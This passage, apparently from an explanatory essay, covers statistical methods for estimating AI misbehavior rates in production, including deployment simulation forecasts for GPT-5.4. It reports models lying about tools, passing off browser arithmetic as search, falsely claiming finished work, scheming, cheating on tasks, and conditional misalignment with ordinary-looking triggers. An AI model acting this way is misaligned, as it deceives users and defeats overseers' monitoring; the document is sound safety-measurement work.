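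None of these counts gives the prevalence of risk, because clinicians had not reviewed the unflagged sessions or the ones that the classifier caught. Stamatis and colleagues therefore drew 600 sessions at random from the 20,000 and had clinicians label them without seeing the automated results. The clinicians found risk in 6. The language model, using the December threshold, flagged 11: all 6 true cases and 5 of the other 594. Its sensitivity was thus 6/6 and its specificity 589/594, or 99.16%. The flagged share was 11/600, or 1.83%, and the correction gives

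(0.0183 + 0.9916 − 1) / (1 + 0.9916 − 1) = 0.010

or 1.0%. Without the correction, the prevalence would have been nearly twice as high. This particular result was guaranteed, because both error rates come from the same 600 sessions, and the clinicians' 6 out of 600 is already 1.0%.

The correction is useful for sessions that clinicians have not labeled. The language model flagged 2.24% of sessions in the December batch, and the same error rates imply a true prevalence of about 1.4%. This estimate is rough. The sensitivity figure comes from six cases, so its 95% interval extends down to 54%, which would make the prevalence 2.6%. The interval for specificity extends down to 98.1%, which would make the prevalence 0.35%.

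Even a precise figure would apply only to Ash. People come to a mental-health chatbot partly because they are in distress, so risk should be far more common there than in a general chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Part of the twentyfold gap arises because the Ash figure counts sessions, each of which contains many messages.

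### Rare triggers

A grader with a small error rate can greatly overcount a rare trigger, just as it can a rare misbehavior. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 conversations contain a trigger, and that the grader catches all of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 110 conversations, 11 times the true number, even though it classifies about 99.9% of conversations correctly. OpenAI notes in a post on its mental-health figures that even a highly accurate test for a condition that affects 1 in 10,000 people may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Its estimate for messages with signs of psychosis or mania is also 1 in 10,000, and the post gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of its graders.

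The formula can remove the false alarms only if the tester knows the false-positive rate very precisely. If she believed the rate was 0.08% when it was actually 0.1%, the corrected prevalence would be 30 per 100,000, three times the true value. If she believed it was 0.12%, the corrected prevalence would be −10 per 100,000. People would have to label about 380,000 conversations without the trigger to measure a rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, and an error of that size would still be as large as the true prevalence.

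Having people check everything the grader flags takes much less work. In the example, they would review 110 conversations to find the 10 real cases. The estimate is then the number of confirmed cases divided by the grader's sensitivity and by the total number of conversations. Checking removes the false alarms, but the number of missed cases remains uncertain. If the grader catches only half of the true cases, the confirmed count has to be doubled, and measuring the share it catches requires true cases from a source other than the grader.

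### When the count is zero

The 3/n limit for tests without failures also applies to triggers that never appear in a sample. If the true prevalence is r, the chance that n independent conversations contain none is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives roughly 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 100,000 conversations, the 95% upper limit is 0.003%. Equivalently, Sheahan and Carroll note that an event with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size.

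The 3/n limit assumes that the grader would have recognized the trigger. If the grader catches only half of the cases, the limit doubles to 6/n. The conversations also have to be independent, but triggers tend to cluster by user. In WildChat, one well-known jailbreak prompt appeared 3,903 times from only 211 users. When a few people account for most occurrences, a sample can easily miss all of them, and the real upper limit is higher than 3/n.

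The upper limit on a failure rate depends on which sessions are in the denominator. In the random sample of 600 Ash sessions, clinicians found no at-risk user who went without crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues apply the rule of three and put the upper limit at 3/600, or 0.5% of all sessions. But only 6 of those sessions involved risk, so the sample gives little evidence about how often Ash fails a person at risk. The rule of three is a poor approximation for so few sessions. The exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/6), gives an upper limit of 39% for sessions involving risk.

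## Why might triggers be rarer or commoner than assumed?

When nobody has counted how often a trigger occurs in real conversations, a tester has to guess from the scenario she wrote. She may guess too high if the scenario seems typical of real use but depends on a coincidence, or too low if it seems far-fetched but the part that makes the model misbehave is ordinary.

### Scenarios with several conditions

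Written scenarios often combine several conditions to give the model every reason to misbehave. Suppose a test for deception combines a broken search tool (found in 1% of conversations), a user who threatens to complain (0.5%), a tight deadline (5%) and a question whose answer the user can't check (20%). If these conditions were independent, the prevalence of the combination would be their product:

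0.01 × 0.005 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0000005

This is 1 in 2 million conversations. Even if the model lied every time, the scenario would add only 0.05 failures per 100,000 conversations.

Conditions in real conversations are seldom independent, since broken tools annoy people and people with deadlines have less patience. The correct calculation multiplies the frequency of each condition *given the ones before it*. If 10% of users with a broken tool make threats, 30% of those have a deadline, and half of those can't check the answer, the prevalence is

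0.01 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.00015

or about 1 in 6,700, which is 300 times the first estimate. Dependence can also make a combination rarer. An agent that works unattended overnight will seldom have a user who sends it threats. A tester who knows nothing about the dependence can say only that the combination is no commoner than its rarest condition, which here means at most 0.5%.

Real conversations with Claude give some evidence that conditions occur together. Sharma and colleagues found that the more vulnerable or reliant a user seemed, the more likely the conversation was to have moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had this potential, compared with under 1% of those on software development. The link with vulnerability and reliance partly reflects user behaviors that go together,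 because the ratings for value judgments and actions depend largely on what the user does, such as handing decisions over to the model. The same model also rated every feature of a conversation, and it may be more likely to flag one worrying sign after flagging another.

Some of the conditions may also be unnecessary. If the model in the example lies just as often when there is no deadline and the user can check the answer, the trigger is just a broken tool plus a threat, with a prevalence of 0.1%. A tester can check this by varying each condition independently. *SchemeArena* (2026) uses this design to study which conditions lead agents to scheme, meaning to pursue a goal while concealing it. Four conditions that can each be on or off make 16 versions of a scenario, so running each version 100 times would take 1,600 runs. That is feasible for short conversations but takes a lot of compute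 for long agent tasks.

### Prompts chosen because a model failed

Prompts chosen for a test set because a model failed on them will usually produce fewer failures when they are run again, even on the same model. This effect, called regression to the mean, occurs because some of the original failures happened by chance.

Suppose a model answers 100,000 production prompts once each. It has a 50% chance of failing on each of 1,000 hard prompts and a 0.5% chance on each of the other 99,000. On average, it fails on 500 hard prompts and 495 easy ones, and the tester collects all 995 into a test set. If she reruns the same model on them, it will fail on about 250 of the hard prompts and two or three of the easy ones. Its failure rate on this set falls from 100% to about 25%, although the model hasn't changed. A new model that fails equally often overall, but has a different 1,000 hard prompts,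 would fail on less than 1% of the set.

Chance failures also make triggers look more common than they are. Nearly half of the test set consists of ordinary prompts on which the model happened to fail, and most traffic resembles these prompts. If the tester counts all the matching traffic and assumes it fails at the test set's rate of 25%, she will greatly overestimate how often the model fails in real use.

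Each of OpenAI's Challenging Prompts had produced misbehavior from an earlier model at least once, but GPT-5 failed on no more than 24.1% of them in any category. Part of this drop is presumably real progress, and separating that from regression to the mean would require rerunning the earlier models on the same prompts. Failure rates don't fall with every release, since GPT-5.1 failed more often than GPT-5 in all eight categories where either model failed. Regression to the mean doesn't affect that comparison because neither model was used to select the prompts.

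The rate probably falls less when the new model closely resembles the one used for selection. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) studied datasets filtered to keep language questions that were hard for a chosen model. The results depended heavily on which model was used for filtering, and the filtered set could be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model. A developer's next model may therefore share more of its predecessor's failures than a competitor's model would.

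### Ordinary features that act as triggers

A tester's list may omit triggers that she regards as background. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces many odd failures to accidental patterns in the data that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. For instance, if the coding examples in that data are unusually formal, the model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code.

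One automated search for such failures uses a model to write prompts that combine up to five features, such as a language or a topic, and a grader to score the tested model's replies. The search then favors the features that appeared in the worst failures. In these tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request, apparently because the request mentioned invoices and vouchers. GPT-5.1 replied with computer code to a list of weather-dependent plans that contained the word "if" several times. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it said this was wrong, then gave 13 as the correct answer.

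Murray and colleagues reworded each of the worst prompts 20 times and sampled 100 replies to every version. The average failure rate was generally still in the tens of percent, except for misplaced mathematics. But they did not measure how often such prompts occur in real traffic, and most of the failures are more annoying than dangerous.

More serious misbehavior can have equally ordinary triggers, at least in models trained to have them. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied a known effect, emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each.

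The models looked safe when asked the questions in the usual way. Even with 90% insecure code in the training mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. The researchers then added an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, which resembles a coding task. With only 20% insecure code, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. The misalignment was as broad as in earlier work on emergent misalignment, extending to subjects unrelated to code.

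Further harmless training reduced the effect without removing it. GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but still gave them 0.41% of the time when the coding instruction was added. In another experiment, the trigger was a sea-related context. GPT-4o trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip and never to one bored on a road trip.

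A common trigger with a low failure rate can cause far more failures than a rare one with a high rate. The table below combines two of the measured rates with invented figures for how common the triggers are, and adds a secret phrase that always causes failure.

| Trigger | Assumed prevalence | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-like formatting | 10% | 0.41% | 41 |
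| Fishing trip | 0.01% | 8.7% | 0.9 |
| Secret phrase | 0.0001% | 100% | 0.1 |

A test designer would find the secret phrase the most alarming of the three triggers, and a test containing it would have the highest failure rate. But the formatting trigger causes about 400 times as many failures in production. A test that uses only plain questions would miss almost all of these failures, so a model could do well on it and still fail in production.

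The figure of 41 is not a forecast. Real coding requests mostly ask for code, which gives a model fewer chances to express a misaligned view than an open-ended question does. Dubiński and colleagues also deliberately put the bad examples into the training data, and describe their small-scale training as a toy setting. They cite a more realistic case from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on tasks. The misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests. An agentic setting would be a common trigger, since people ordinarily use these models for agentic work.

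Some developers use inoculation prompting, in which they add an instruction to the training prompts that makes a bad behavior seem acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn to do it in general. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on a model that had learned to adopt Hitler's persona when a prompt contained a particular formatting instruction. The inoculation often worked when there was no system prompt, but the persona returned when the system prompt resembled the one used in training, and sometimes when it said the opposite ("Never adopt any unexpected characters"). Testers are unlikely to guess every trigger of this kind, and searching logs for the exact training prompt would undercount them. But the persona also required the formatting instruction, so the whole combination would be rare in ordinary traffic.

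### Users who look for prompts that work

Real users learn which prompts get them what they want, so how common a trigger is depends partly on how the model responds to it. Suppose 1,000 people each try a prompt once, and the model misbehaves for 100 of them. Those 100 each use the prompt 20 more times, and the model misbehaves half the time, while the other 900 people give up. The prompt has been used 3,000 times and caused 1,100 failures. A tester who counted only the first attempts and multiplied them by the 10% failure rate would have predicted 100 failures.

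Some users repeatedly seek out misbehavior. The 211 WildChat users who sent the same well-known jailbreak used it about 18 times each on average. In conversations where Claude might distort a user's view of reality, Sharma and colleagues found that the most common pattern was for users to seek out the distortions and build on them. Most of the groups of conversations they examined got worse as the conversations went on. In separate data from users who had given feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. That doesn't establish that satisfied users went on to seek more such conversations, and people who leave feedback may not be typical.

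Triggers can also become rarer. Developers can more easily notice and block a jailbreak once it is popular, and people may then stop using it. A prevalence estimate made at its peak would then be too high for the next model.

### Long tasks and new tools

An agent that performs a long task has many more chances to meet an obstacle than a chatbot that answers one question. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agentic run can involve hundreds of tool calls and that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment. If each call independently has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that a task with n calls contains at least one failure is

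1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If each tool call independently has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 0.2% in a chat with two calls and 18% in an agent task with 200, about 90 times as high. A tester who took the prevalence from chats would therefore badly underestimate how many agent tasks contain the trigger. Real tool failures cluster, because one outage can break dozens of calls in the same task, so the true share of affected tasks would be below 18%. An agent that keeps hitting the same obstacle may also be more likely to work around it than one that hits it once.

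New tools can quickly make some triggers more common. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside software. Tools that let an agent change something, rather than read or reason about it, grew from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those for operating a browser or a whole computer. If a trigger can occur only when an agent is able to act, an estimate of its prevalence per tool use from November 2024 could be 2.4 times too low by February 2026. The figures use downloads to measure tool use, and the researchers did not observe whether agents called the tools.

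Traffic from before a tool was available contains no contexts that depend on it. Calculator hacking, for example, requires a model with a browser. New tools may also remove triggers, since a model has fewer occasions to lie about search results if its search tool rarely breaks.

### How often each prompt is run

So far, "trigger" has meant a feature of the context that a tester can define in advance. Testers may instead use the word for any prompt on which they have seen the model fail, and then the number of triggers they count depends on how many times they ran each prompt.

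Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured this with the 5,694 prompts of AIR-Bench, the source of the refusal rates discussed earlier. They ran two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, five times on each prompt, and then 150 times in a separate experiment. These are the results for Qwen. The middle row is calculated from the other two.

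| | 5 runs per prompt | 150 runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with at least one failure | 771 (13.5%) | 1,554 (27.3%) |
| Failure rate on those prompts | 55% | 28% |
| Failure rate on all prompts | 7.50% | 7.54% |

The number of apparent triggers doubled while the overall failure rate hardly changed. For Gemma, the number of prompts with a failure rose from 84 to 290, but the overall rate stayed at 0.63%.

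A prompt with a 1% failure rate will fail at least once in about 5% of five-run tests and 78% of 150-run tests. Qwen seldom fails on most of the extra prompts in the second experiment, so including them enlarged the group and lowered its average failure rate.

An estimate is sound if the prevalence and the failure rate are measured over the same number of runs. In the table, 13.5% × 55% and 27.3% × 28% both come to about 7.5%. Combining the prevalence from 150 runs with the failure rate from five (27.3% × 55%) would give 15%, twice the true figure. The opposite mistake (13.5% × 28%) would give 3.7%. A tester can avoid the problem by defining the stratum by prompt content and averaging the failure rate over all its prompts, including those with no observed failures.

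Regression to the mean also appears here. Seven of Qwen's 771 prompts and eight of Gemma's 84 produced no failures in the 150 later runs. Each of these prompts had failed at least once in five earlier runs, an observed rate of 20% or more. Based on the later runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 2%.

Grading errors matter more as the number of runs grows. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would flag 78% of harmless prompts at least once in 150 runs. Broadwater and Broadwater's automated grader matched a human's grades on 80% of 200 responses, and the human found about a fifth of the responses it flagged as failures acceptable. Some of the additional 783 prompts may therefore not be triggers under any definition. Broadwater and Broadwater also did not test the method on production traffic, where a popular prompt may be sent far more than 150 times.

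Failures seem to cluster around particular subjects. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the results of the five-run experiment and used it to rank by risk the prompts on which Qwen had not yet failed. In the riskiest tenth, 41% produced a failure in the later runs, compared with 16% of all the ranked prompts. Choosing the prompts most similar to known failures worked nearly as well. A tester who finds one trigger can therefore expect others among similar prompts, and counting only the exact prompts that have failed will probably underestimate the number of triggers.

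### Drift

Even an accurate count becomes outdated as people change how they use a model or what they use it for. Williams and colleagues compared how much a model's misbehavior rates varied from week to week in ChatGPT with how much they changed from one model to the next. For the median category, the rate varied more within one deployment than between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile, it varied more between deployments, so the largest changes came with new models.

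Some of the variation in weekly failure rates may have nothing to do with users, because OpenAI updated its system prompts (the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation) and made other adjustments during each deployment. Chance is another possible cause. If the weekly rates for GPT-5 came from the roughly 200,000 conversations in its main sample, which spans 14 weeks, a category with 5 failures per 100,000 would average less than one flagged reply a week, so its rate would vary from week to week even if nothing had changed.

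A cleaner comparison holds the model fixed. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply to conversation openings from its own deployment in March 2026 and to openings from GPT-5.2's deployment, sampled between December and January. The misbehavior rates in the two sets of replies differed by at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. So changes in what people brought to ChatGPT over a couple of months had a modest effect on these rates, at least in the filtered traffic they studied. They warn that this may not hold after a sudden change in what models can do.

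Drift over longer periods may be larger. In user feedback on Claude, Sharma and colleagues found that interactions with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, judgments or actions became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Two new Claude models came out at about that time, but the people giving feedback may also have changed, or users may have come to trust the model more. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these possible causes.

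Williams and colleagues suggest that the most recent traffic may be better for forecasting the next release than the longer window they used. But a few recent weeks cover less seasonal variation, so a developer who relies on them could miss a trigger that is common only at certain times of year, such as students asking for help during exams.

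## How well have forecasts of production rates done?

A developer can check a forecast of a misbehavior rate by releasing the model and measuring the rate in real traffic. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, comparing three ways of forecasting how often it would misbehave in ChatGPT. The simplest assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The second converted GPT-5.4's scores on Challenging Prompts into production rates, using the relationship between the two in earlier models. The third was deployment simulation, in which GPT-5.4 responded to real conversations between users and GPT-5.2.

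The previous model's rate is a hard forecast to beat because misbehavior rates often change little between releases. Rates for 9 of the 20 categories in the study changed by less than a factor of 1.5 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. A developer already has the previous rate, so a new method is worth the effort only if it predicts more accurately.

### Fitting a line to three models

To calibrate Challenging Prompts, Williams and colleagues took each category's test failure rate x and production rate q for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

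log q = α log x + β

The slope α measures how strongly the production rate varies with the test rate. If α is 1, the two rates keep a constant ratio, so a single discount factor is enough for that category. If α is 0.5, a model that fails the test four times as often as another misbehaves twice as often in production. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is the value of q on the line at its test rate. Because zero has no logarithm, each rate of K failures in N responses was replaced with (K + ½)/(N + 1), a standard adjustment called Jeffreys smoothing.

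For harassment, the three earlier models failed 24.1%, 29.4% and 19.0% of the test prompts, and their production rates were 32.0, 70.4 and 56.0 per 100,000 turns. The best-fitting slope is about 0.43. GPT-5.4 failed 21.0% of the prompts, which gives a forecast of 47.6, and the observed rate was 63.4. That is a fairly good forecast, but GPT-5.4's test score contributed little to it, because the geometric mean of the three earlier production rates was already 50.

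A line has two parameters, so three points are barely enough to judge how well it fits. The textbook 80% prediction interval for harassment runs from about 6 to 390 per 100,000 turns. The 95% interval runs from less than 0.01 per 100,000 turns to more than 100% of turns.

With so few points, the line can slope the wrong way, as it does for sexual content, where the earlier models with higher test rates had lower production rates. GPT-5.4 failed more of these test prompts than GPT-5.2 (6.7% against 3.9%), so the line forecast that the production rate would fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000. The rate instead rose to 110.2, the direction the test results alone had suggested.

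The new model passed every test prompt for non-violent wrongdoing. The forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 11.4, about 16 times as high. With no failures, the smoothed test rate is ½/(N + 1), so it depends only on the number of prompts, N. Working backward from the forecast suggests that N was roughly 300. On the same line, a perfect score on 100 prompts would have given a forecast of about 1.8, and a perfect score on 1,000 would have given 0.3. A single failure among the 300 would have more than doubled the forecast. The forecast also required extending the line far beyond its data, since every earlier model had failed at least 7.7% of the prompts.

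For extremism, no model had failed any prompt, so any slope in the line reflects differences in how many responses OpenAI graded. The forecast was 0.1 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 4.6.

Fitting the line to more models would make it steadier, but only if their scores were comparable. OpenAI has repeatedly changed its prompts and graders, so a developer would have to rerun every old model on the current test before adding it to the fit.

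### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation skips the conversion from test rate to production rate. Williams and colleagues carry it out in five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from the old model's recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
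3. Search the new replies automatically for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior.
4. Add any important new kinds to the list of categories, fix the grader's instructions for each, and count the failures. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare.

In importance-weighting terms, this method draws prompts directly from p(x), so every conversation has a weight of 1. If the grader flags 25 of 200,000 replies, the forecast is 12.5 per 100,000 turns. Nobody has to list triggers, estimate their prevalence or decide what a written scenario represents.

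The forecast still assumes that people will bring the same conversations to the new model. It also simulates only one reply, in a conversation the old model helped to shape, so it misses any differences the new model would have made in earlier turns. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

Williams and colleagues studied 11 categories of disallowed or sensitive content and 9 others, mostly forms of deception such as lying about tools. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments and measured GPT-5.4's rates 7 to 21 days after its release.

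They preregistered the forecasts and statistical tests, filing both before looking at the results. They first filed on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic, filed new forecasts on April 20, and first looked at the outcomes on April 21. The forecasts in the main analysis were therefore completed after the release but before they looked at the outcomes.

After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes. One was a programming error in the calibrated test forecasts. The other was a transcription error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both corrections strengthened the simulation's rivals, so there is little reason to suspect that the team chose them to flatter its own method. These are the p-values at each stage, where a low value favors simulation:

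| Version of the analysis | Simulation against previous rate | Simulation against calibrated test |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either rival. Williams and colleagues say that the final p-value of 0.047 should not count as confirmatory, although it is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

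The tests score a forecast by how surprising it makes the observed count. If the forecast rate is p and K of N replies fail, the loss is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and a lower loss is better. For each category, Williams and colleagues subtracted the rival's loss from the simulation's. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. They therefore recalculated the average difference under every possible combination of signs and counted how many combinations favored simulation at least as strongly as the real one. Nine categories have 512 combinations, and 24 of them did, which gives 0.047.

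This table gives the forecasts for the nine categories that have a Challenging Prompts score. All rates are per 100,000 turns. The multiplicative error in the last row is the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller, so 2× means the forecast was either double or half the observed rate.

| Category | Observed | Simulation | Calibrated test | Previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
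| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
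| **Median multiplicative error** | | **1.5×** | **1.9×** | **1.4×** |

Simulation had a lower loss than the calibrated test in six of the nine categories. Most of its overall advantage came from non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism, where the calibrated test failed and the previous rate did not. When the published losses are added up, the previous rate's advantage over the calibrated test is about 95% as large as simulation's. A developer who could not use simulation would therefore have done better to assume that rates would stay the same than to use the calibrated test.

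Simulation had a lower loss than the previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The average depends heavily on common misbehaviors. The 2.5× error on fabricated facts (127.2 per 100,000 forecast, 322.3 observed) added about 40 times as much to the loss as the 3.5× error on extremism. A developer who cares most about rare, serious categories might prefer to compare multiplicative errors. By that measure the two methods were also nearly tied, with median errors of about 1.5× each across the 20 categories.

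Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better where rates changed more. It was closer than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This comparison somewhat favors simulation, because using the previous rate as a forecast assumes no change and so is always off by at least 1.5× in the first group. A developer also doesn't know in advance which categories will change. Still, developers most need to know about large changes, and the previous rate can't predict them.

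Lying about tools is the best example of such a warning. GPT-5.2's rate was 65.0 per 100,000. The simulation predicted 198.2 for GPT-5.4, and the observed rate was 206.8. The simulation was less helpful for emotional reliance, where it predicted a fall from 12.6 to 10.6 but the rate rose to 32.1. OpenAI's hard test also pointed to an improvement.

Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5×, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some misbehaviors are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the observed rates, and the previous rates have one of about 0.87.

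### Rises and falls

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care less about the exact rate than about whether it will go up or down. Williams and colleagues compared how well simulation and the uncalibrated Challenging Prompts scores predicted this direction for the nine categories across three model changes. The production rate changed by at least 1.5× in 13 of these 27 cases. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

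Three of the test's six mistakes were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score. Williams and colleagues counted these ties as wrong, which is reasonable because a test whose score never changes gives no warning. But the simulation's three correct answers on extremism were fragile. For GPT-5.4, for example, it forecast a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000. If it used about 200,000 conversations, those smoothed rates correspond to one flagged reply for the old model and two for the new one. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the test in 7 of 10. The simulation still did better, but chance could easily produce a difference that small.

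For the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and the test 9 times, both close to a coin flip. Misreading a small change does less harm, but developers can't rely on a small predicted improvement.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic in the browser and presents it as a search. GPT-5.2 did this 11.0 times per 100,000 turns. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. In a simulation of 200,000 conversations, the predicted rate would produce about 3 flagged replies and the actual rate about 70.

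To find the cause, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4's replay of its own traffic as well as its replay of GPT-5.2's. The total error splits into two factors:

observed rate / forecast = (observed rate / replay of own traffic) × (replay of own traffic / forecast)

The first factor holds the model and the kind of traffic fixed, so it measures how far the replay environment differs from the real product. The second compares two replays of the same model, so it measures how far the traffic changed. A forecast can look perfect because the two errors cancel, for example if the environment halves a rate and the older traffic doubles it.

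The change in traffic never accounted for more than about 2.5× in any category, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21× error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed the difference. Making tools realistic is harder, because a replayed web search may return something different from the original, and a model can misuse its browser only if the browser behaves as it did in production.

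The environment can also bias the estimated rate for a category in the same direction for every model. When GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 replayed their own traffic, they produced harassment at 34.2 and 37.6 per 100,000 turns, while their production rates were 70.4 and 56.0. The forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 was similarly too low.

A developer can partly remove such a bias by using the simulation only for the relative change:

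forecast = previous rate × (new model's replay rate / old model's replay rate)

For harassment, this correction gives 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 = 54.4, much closer to the observed 63.4. Across all nine categories in the table, it reduces the median error for GPT-5.4 from about 1.5× to 1.25×. Among the two earlier releases, the median error falls from 1.9× to 1.7× for GPT-5.2 but rises slightly for GPT-5.1. The correction works only to the extent that the environment distorts both models equally, and it adds the sampling noise of a second simulation.

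Williams and colleagues also tested whether the search for unfamiliar misbehavior had missed anything. They had predicted that no new kind would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 turns of GPT-5.4's traffic, and their audit of that traffic found none. This conclusion assumes that the audit detects any new kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for that assumption is weak, because they could test it on only one new kind, calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

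### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of them. The resulting estimates were off from production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT traffic. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, and were right 63.9% of the time.

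That is a good result for conversations collected two or three years earlier, and an outsider has no previous production rate to use instead. But a single forecast can be much further off than the average. In a companion analysis with two more models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 would therefore be compatible with a production rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

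Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in six categories they associate with agents as in the other categories. The six include lying about tools, claiming to have finished work, and promising to work in the background. This is hard to reconcile with their average of 3.6× for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two figures probably use different kinds of average, and a few very large errors probably account for the 37. Either way, WildChat is a poor basis for forecasting how a model will behave with tools. One exception is calculator hacking by GPT-5.1, which occurred at similar rates in the WildChat replay and in production.

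Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect deception. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from 2.5× to 3.1× in the main study, a difference that Williams and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which a grader can hardly detect without seeing the model's doubts.

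Anyone can replay WildChat, so it can be used to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 of its prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented conversations. For those models, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). This supports the ranking, but the accuracy of the rates could not be checked because the other developers' production rates were not available. Sheahan and Carroll also warn that an OpenAI model may judge other OpenAI models leniently.

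### Simulating coding agents

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's tool calls read or change files and online services. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the damage that the simulation is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools' responses.

They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The model that imitated the tools had the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to online services. The original run let the model reproduce real tool failures.

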